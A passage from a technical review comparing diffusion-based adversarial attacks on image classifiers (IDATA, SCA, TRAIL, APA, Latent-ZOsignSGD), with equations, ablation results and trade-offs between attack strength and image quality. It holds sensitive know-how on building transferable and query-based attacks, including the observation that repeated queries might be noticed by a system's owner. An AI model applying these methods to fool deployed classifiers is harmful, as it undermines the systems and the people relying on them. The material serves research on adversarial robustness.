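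FID improved less, from 62.9 to 61.9 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Clean photographs score 57.8 in this test, so HAM removed about a fifth of the FID that DiffAttack adds. With Inception-v3, FID worsened from 62.2 to 64.7. That surrogate also had the largest gain in strength, from 34.5% to 56.1%, so HAM still trades some image quality for strength.

The restored statistics also don't protect fur in particular, because they describe a whole channel. If the dog's coat loses variation and the grass gains the same amount, the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

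### Exact inversion and broad edits

IDATA, from Pan and colleagues, makes DDIM inversion exact by keeping two copies of the latent, $p$ and $q$, and updating each with the noise predicted from the other. Leaving out an extra step that mixes the copies, one denoising step is

$$p_{t-1} = a_t p_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(q_t), \qquad q_{t-1} = a_t q_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(p_{t-1})$$

The program can reverse the step using only values it already has. Starting from $p_{t-1}$ and $q_{t-1}$, it calculates $\epsilon_\theta(p_{t-1})$ to get $q_t$, then uses $q_t$ to recover $p_t$. IDATA also saves memory this way.

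IDATA's other main component uses a wavelet transform to split the noisy latent into a broad part and a fine part, and lets the attack change only the broad one. In effect, the four latent positions in each 2 by 2 block, which covers 16 by 16 pixels, have to shift together. Pan and colleagues tested IDATA's two main components separately.

| Exact inversion | Broad edits only | Average success rate | LPIPS |
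|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1% | 0.162 |
| Yes | No | 67.3% | 0.159 |
| No | Yes | 64.4% | 0.143 |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0% | 0.138 |

Exact inversion hardly changes LPIPS. Almost all of the improvement comes from restricting the attack to broad edits, which lowers its success rate by 2 to 3 points. The Latent Transfer Attack's blurring involved the same kind of trade-off but lowered that attack's success rate far more.

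Broad edits also survive purification well. When Mixer-B was both the surrogate and the victim, four purifying defences lowered IDATA's success rate by an average of 6.2 points and DiffAttack's by 18.1.

The LPIPS scores may overstate IDATA's visual quality, because its objective includes LPIPS. An attack that minimises a metric will tend to do well on it, whether or not people see an improvement. IDATA also has a lower (better) FID than DiffAttack, at 59.8 against 62.6 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and FID isn't in its objective.

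A broad edit to the latent can still alter fine texture. Each latent position stores hair and colour together, so shifting it can change both. During the twenty denoising steps that follow, the network may redraw fine detail to match the new broad pattern. IDATA also loses the detail that the encoder discards, because it uses a 4-channel latent.

Diffusion-based attacks can exaggerate texture as well as erase it. Pan and colleagues found that several, including DiffAttack and ACA, made a steamed bun in their example pictures look unnaturally sharp.

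*SCA* (2024) uses a different inversion, based on the older kind of diffusion model that adds fresh randomness at every step. In general, such a step has the form

$$z_{t-1} = m_t(z_t) + \sigma_t n_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - m_t(z_t)}{\sigma_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the network's prediction and $n_t$ is the random part. The program prepares a series of noisy versions of the photograph's latent and solves for the $n_t$ that leads from each one to the next. Replaying these arrays reproduces the latent exactly, apart from rounding. After an edit, they should continue to pull the result towards the photograph's structure, since they contain much of the information about it.

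This inversion requires an extra array of noise for every step. Zhao and colleagues list SCA among the attacks meant to improve both transfer and imperceptibility, but neither they nor Pan and colleagues include it in their comparisons. The exact inversion in IDATA did little to improve LPIPS by itself, so SCA's inversion may not help much either.

### Adapting the model to the photograph

A pretrained diffusion model has learned what dogs in general look like, which may be why it replaces one dog's coat with a more typical one. TRAIL retrains the denoising network for each photograph, using an objective with two terms:

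$$\min_\theta\; -\alpha\,J\bigl(\mathrm{DM}_\theta(x), y\bigr) + \beta\,\bigl\|x - \mathrm{DM}_\theta(x)\bigr\|$$

$\mathrm{DM}_\theta(x)$ is the picture produced by adding noise to the photograph and denoising it with weights $\theta$. The first term rewards fooling the surrogate, and the second keeps the output close to the photograph. After 100 rounds of training, the program adds noise to the photograph through 8 of 80 steps, then denoises it with the new weights, using the gradient of the same objective to steer each step.

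In tests by Xue, Zhang and colleagues, TRAIL transferred better than DiffAttack with all four surrogates, by margins ranging from 4.1 points with ViT-B to 13.0 with MobileNet-v2. TRAIL images made on ResNet-50 also fooled CLIP 70.4% of the time, against 55.9% for DiffAttack, although CLIP mislabelled 30.6% of the original photographs.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues say that TRAIL makes minimal alterations to the photographs, but they support this mainly with example pictures. They don't compare its LPIPS or FID with any other attack's. They do show that SSIM falls and the pictures get visibly worse as they noise the photograph through more steps.

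TRAIL may lose fine detail in fur. The second term measures pixel error, which tends to favour smoother pictures, as it did with Stability AI's retrained decoder. TRAIL also adds random noise instead of inverting the photograph, so the network has to reproduce the hairs from what it learned in those 100 rounds.

APA pursues visual consistency and attack strength separately, whereas TRAIL combines them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict, so optimising for both at once can strengthen the attack by ruining the picture. APA therefore first trains a small set of extra weights until the diffusion model reproduces the photograph well, and then edits the latent to fool the surrogate.

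This order doesn't prevent damage. APA-GC has a worse LPIPS score than DiffAttack, and APA bent the brick wall and left scribbles on the racetrack.

A likely explanation is that the first stage fits the model to the photograph's own latent, while the second stage moves away from that latent. A model fitted to reproduce a brick wall correctly from one latent may not do so from a neighbouring one. The further the attack moves to gain strength, the less the first stage helps. Measuring visual consistency again during the second stage might keep the wall straight, but it would bring back the conflict that Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

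### Using the victim's answers

All of the transfer attacks have to guess how an unknown victim will respond, and they often make larger changes to be safe. Chen, Cheng and colleagues' Latent-ZOsignSGD asks the victim instead. The program makes small random changes $u_i$ to the latent, estimates the picture that each would lead to, and collects the victim's output probabilities. From these it estimates the direction that increases the loss. In its basic form, the estimate is

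$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{J(z + \rho u_i) - J(z)}{\rho}\,u_i$$

where $k$ is the number of random changes and $\rho$ is their size. Each term rewards a direction in proportion to how much it hurt the classification. With few samples the estimate is rough, and with more it gets closer to the true gradient. The program then moves every number in the latent by a fixed amount according to the sign of $\hat g$.

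With up to 720 queries per picture, the attack reduced the victim models' accuracy to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. It fooled the models much more often than DiffAttack and degraded the images less. None of the surrogate-based attacks in that comparison did both.

Two features of the design probably explain this. The attack estimates the gradient of the victim classifier itself, so it doesn't need extra changes to allow for differences between classifiers. It also edits only the last quarter of the denoising path, when most shapes are already settled, and tightly limits each change.

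This design requires access to the victim model's output probabilities, but some real systems return only a label. The attacker also has to send hundreds of slightly different versions of each photograph, which the system's owner might notice. DiffAttack needs neither the probabilities nor the repeated queries once it has a surrogate model.

Fewer queries make the attack much weaker, and an attacker limited to 30 per step might do better with DiffAttack.

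Some of the remaining damage probably comes from the autoencoder and the inversion. Judging by Latent-SimBA's score, these steps could account for up to about 70% of Latent-ZOsignSGD's LPIPS distance. Targeting the perturbation better can't reduce that part. An autoencoder with more channels might, but none of these papers compares the same attack on 4-channel and 16-channel latents.
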